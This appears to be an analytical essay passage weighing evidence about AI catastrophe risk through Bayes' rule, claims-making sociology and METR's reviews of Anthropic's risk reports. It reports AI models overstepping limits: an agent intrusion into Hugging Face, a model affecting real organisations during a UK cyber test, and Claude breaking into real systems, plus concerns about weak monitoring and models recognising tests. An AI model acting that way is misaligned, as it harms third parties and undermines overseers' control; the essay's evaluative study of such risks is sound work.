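By Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, the odds that the danger is real after hearing the warnings equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of hearing the warnings if the danger is real divided by the probability of hearing them if it is not.

Suppose someone starts by putting the chance that the danger is real at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If warnings are equally likely whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5 per cent. If they are three times as likely when the danger is real, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. The same calculation can be done with 1,000 possible worlds, 50 of them dangerous. If experts raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 30 per cent of the safe ones, there are warnings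 in 45 dangerous worlds and 285 safe ones. Someone who hears warnings is in one of those 330 worlds, of which 45, or about 14 per cent, are dangerous.

All the figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Evidence | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Estimate moves from 5% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that people would make anyway | 90% | 90% | 5% |
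| Warnings that money makes more common in safe worlds | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Warnings three times likelier if the danger is real | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| A warning that costs the speaker a great deal | 60% | 6% | 34% |
| Reassurance three times likelier if there is no danger | 30% | 90% | 2% |

Funding makes warnings about AI weaker evidence of danger only if it would produce the same warnings if AI were safe. Hospitals pay radiologists to look for tumours, but the radiologists' reports are still informative because they depend on whether a tumour is there. A critic of AI safety funding therefore needs to show that the researchers would have reported a danger whatever they found, not only that they were paid.

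Selection matters because it makes many warnings little stronger as evidence than one. Two independent warnings, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise the estimate from 5 to 32 per cent. If the second speaker only repeats the first, the estimate stays at the 14 per cent reached after the first warning. Many staff at AI companies feared AI before they were hired, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than a hundred people reaching the same conclusion independently.

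Testimony against interest raises the ratio, but a sincere speaker can still be mistaken, so the 34 per cent in the table is generous. People also disagree about what counts as a sacrifice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Dario Amodei and the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed things Anthropic had done at a commercial cost, such as supporting a California safety law and delaying its Mythos model. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of a commitment to slow down alone if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for everything on his list. Critics can nearly always do this, so it is more useful to ask how likely the company would have been to do the same thing if it had not believed in the danger.

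The same test applies to reassurance. A company that would lose money from regulation has reason to call its products safe whether or not they are, so its assurances should hardly lower anyone's estimate of the risk. An embarrassing admission is stronger evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its headline from a disclosure in Anthropic's own risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gives the company credit for alarming disclosures it did not have to make, provided it has not left out the worst.

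The rule cannot produce a trustworthy probability of catastrophe, because nobody can observe how often experts would raise the alarm if there were no danger. It does show what a critic or a supporter would have to establish.

### An inverted moral panic?

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) uses sociology to criticise warnings of catastrophe. It begins by discussing the word "AI", which people use for a statistical method, a chatbot, a data centre or a machine that does not exist. Luccioni and LaCroix show that this causes confusion. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI", but the systems most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive ones, and the data centres now being built are for large language models.

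In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account of moral panic, the press and the authorities exaggerate a threat and blame a "folk devil", usually a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic inverts this pattern, because the main people spreading alarm lead or fund AI companies, and the folk devil is an imaginary version of their own product. Like earlier critics, they think the alarm works as marketing and draws attention away from the industry's use of electricity, water, labour and other people's work. They add that it can justify licensing rules that small competitors cannot afford, and that protesters who attack "AI" as a single independent force help the companies without meaning to.

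Luccioni and LaCroix treat catastrophe as a construction and these present harms as fact. A contextual constructionist could defend much of this, because a data centre's electricity use, unlike an extinction that has not happened, can be measured by anyone with access to the meters. Luccioni's employer gives her a reason to stress environmental harms, but someone else reading the meters would get the same figures.

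The boundary is harder to defend elsewhere. They list "intellectual property theft" among the concrete conflicts, yet later report that many copyright cases are still in progress. They call catastrophic scenarios "speculative" but cite an estimate that AI agents would need 200 gigawatts to replace all of Google's daily searches, which is also a forecast about something that has not happened. It may be a better forecast because it starts from the measured energy use of existing systems, but they would have to make that argument.

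The phrase "moral panic" needs more support. Luccioni and LaCroix define it as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. Judging whether outrage exceeds a future harm requires some estimate of how likely and how bad that harm is, and they give none. Calling a risk "speculative" means that the evidence for it is weak, but a risk with weak evidence can be large or small.

Their marketing explanation also covers only some of the people who warn of AI catastrophe. They acknowledge in their introduction that some of the field's most revered researchers have given such warnings, then name executives, chief scientists and investors as the main proponents. Their source for Huang's remarks on climate is an interview headlined "Jensen Huang Thinks A.I. Alarmism Has Gone Too Far", which fits poorly with a theory that industry leaders cultivate alarm. Even if every executive's warning were pure advertising,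 a listener would have reason to ignore those warnings and return to an earlier estimate of, say, 5 per cent, but no reason to go lower.

Luccioni and LaCroix have a stronger case on the intrusion into Hugging Face, where they argue that talk of "rogue" agents presented OpenAI's security failures as a quirk of the machine. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given by METR's president at a hearing titled "Rogue AI", discussed the same event alongside industry-wide patterns in the risks from AI agents. Both accounts can be right, since a more careful company would have prevented the intrusion, but an ordinary program left connected to the internet does not break into another company. Luccioni and LaCroix make the second point easy to miss by explaining in a footnote that the agents "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets".

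### The same test for a worried author

Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, fears that humanity could lose control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts the AI companies' reassurances because their safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and because good scores on alignment tests may show only that the models learned in training to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that company staff gain from moving fast, whereas outside scientists would share the harm from a catastrophe but gain much less from speed.

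Cotra is less sceptical about the claims on the other side. The essay refers to a "recent wave of misalignment incidents", which presupposes that the models' goals caused them. Calvin's list of mistakes includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later backed away from this explanation, but the cause was still in dispute. Cotra also writes about reducing the risk "to an acceptable level" while saying that there are no settled ways to measure it. Nobody can show that the risk is too high if they can't measure it. A contextual constructionist could reply that not knowing is itself unacceptable when so much is at stake. That is reasonable, but it is a warrant and adds nothing to the grounds.

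Cotra has an interest too, because more outside investigations would mean more work for evaluators such as METR. Cotra partly guards against this by proposing that evaluators publish enough evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions, and admits that METR did not publish its prompts or code for the Hugging Face report. Whatever their interests, authors are easier to trust when they ask for evidence that could prove them wrong.

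### A condition that did not stand still

The assumption that the underlying condition stays constant, which Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch criticised, fails for AI because the technology changed enormously. In 2014 no program could beat a top professional at Go on equal terms or hold a long, sensible conversation. METR (2026) reported in June that AI agents could complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks. An analyst who attributes the alarm of September 2026 to campaigners or donors has to show that the progress alone would not have caused it.

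Even a recent finding can go out of date. Writing in November 2026, Luccioni and LaCroix cite an experiment in which programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools. They present it as evidence of how AI affects work now, but it tested the tools of early 2025.

Anthropic's own assessments changed as well. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". The Next Web reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in February. These ratings are the company's own judgments, not measurements, and the 2025 report covered sabotage, which is not quite the same as catastrophic risk from misalignment. Still, anyone who assumed that the danger was constant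 would be contradicting Anthropic, which had the most reason to say it was.

Rising capability does not prove that the alarm was justified, either. Press interest in AI fell after 2018 while the systems kept improving, so a rise or fall in attention is a poor guide to the underlying condition.

The harm also lies in the future, so an analyst can't compare the claims with a count of actual cases, as Joel Best could for Satanic sacrifices. An analyst can still identify which claims can be checked now.

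| Claim | Can anyone check it now? |
|---|---|
| An Anthropic researcher put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade | Yes, because his post is public |
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction | Yes, and the answer depends on the wording of the question |
| An AI model affected real organisations during a government test | Yes, from the records of the test |
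| AI is greatly speeding up research at Anthropic | Partly, by evaluators with private access |
| Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe | Partly, by testing the models and their safeguards |
| A superintelligence would kill everyone | No |
| People would keep control of a superintelligence | No |

In the government test, Britain's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. This 21 per cent rate applies only to those conditions and does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

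The results of checking also depend on how thorough the search is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A critic who had accepted the first count would have missed one of the four cases, though the company corrected it without being forced to.

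Some of the relevant evidence is not public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasons for them.

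### What METR found

METR's October 2026 review provides evidence about the models and safeguards themselves, which a study of claims-making cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the company's reassurance into numbered claims, such as that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This partly provides the structured claims that Cotra wanted, though claims that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" are still hard to prove wrong.

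In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. A headline could quote the review accurately and be either reassuring or alarming.

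The origins of METR's review deserve the same scrutiny as those of any other claim. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change any conclusion. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent, quoting its own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. These ties would discredit the review if METR approved whatever Anthropic wrote, but in May 2026 METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

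A more serious limit is that the reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A verdict of "low" would therefore be fairly likely even if the risk were high, so it should lower a worried reader's estimate of the risk only a little.

The verdict also covers only the models Anthropic had by 15 July 2026, and as models become more capable, limited capability becomes a weaker reason not to worry. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
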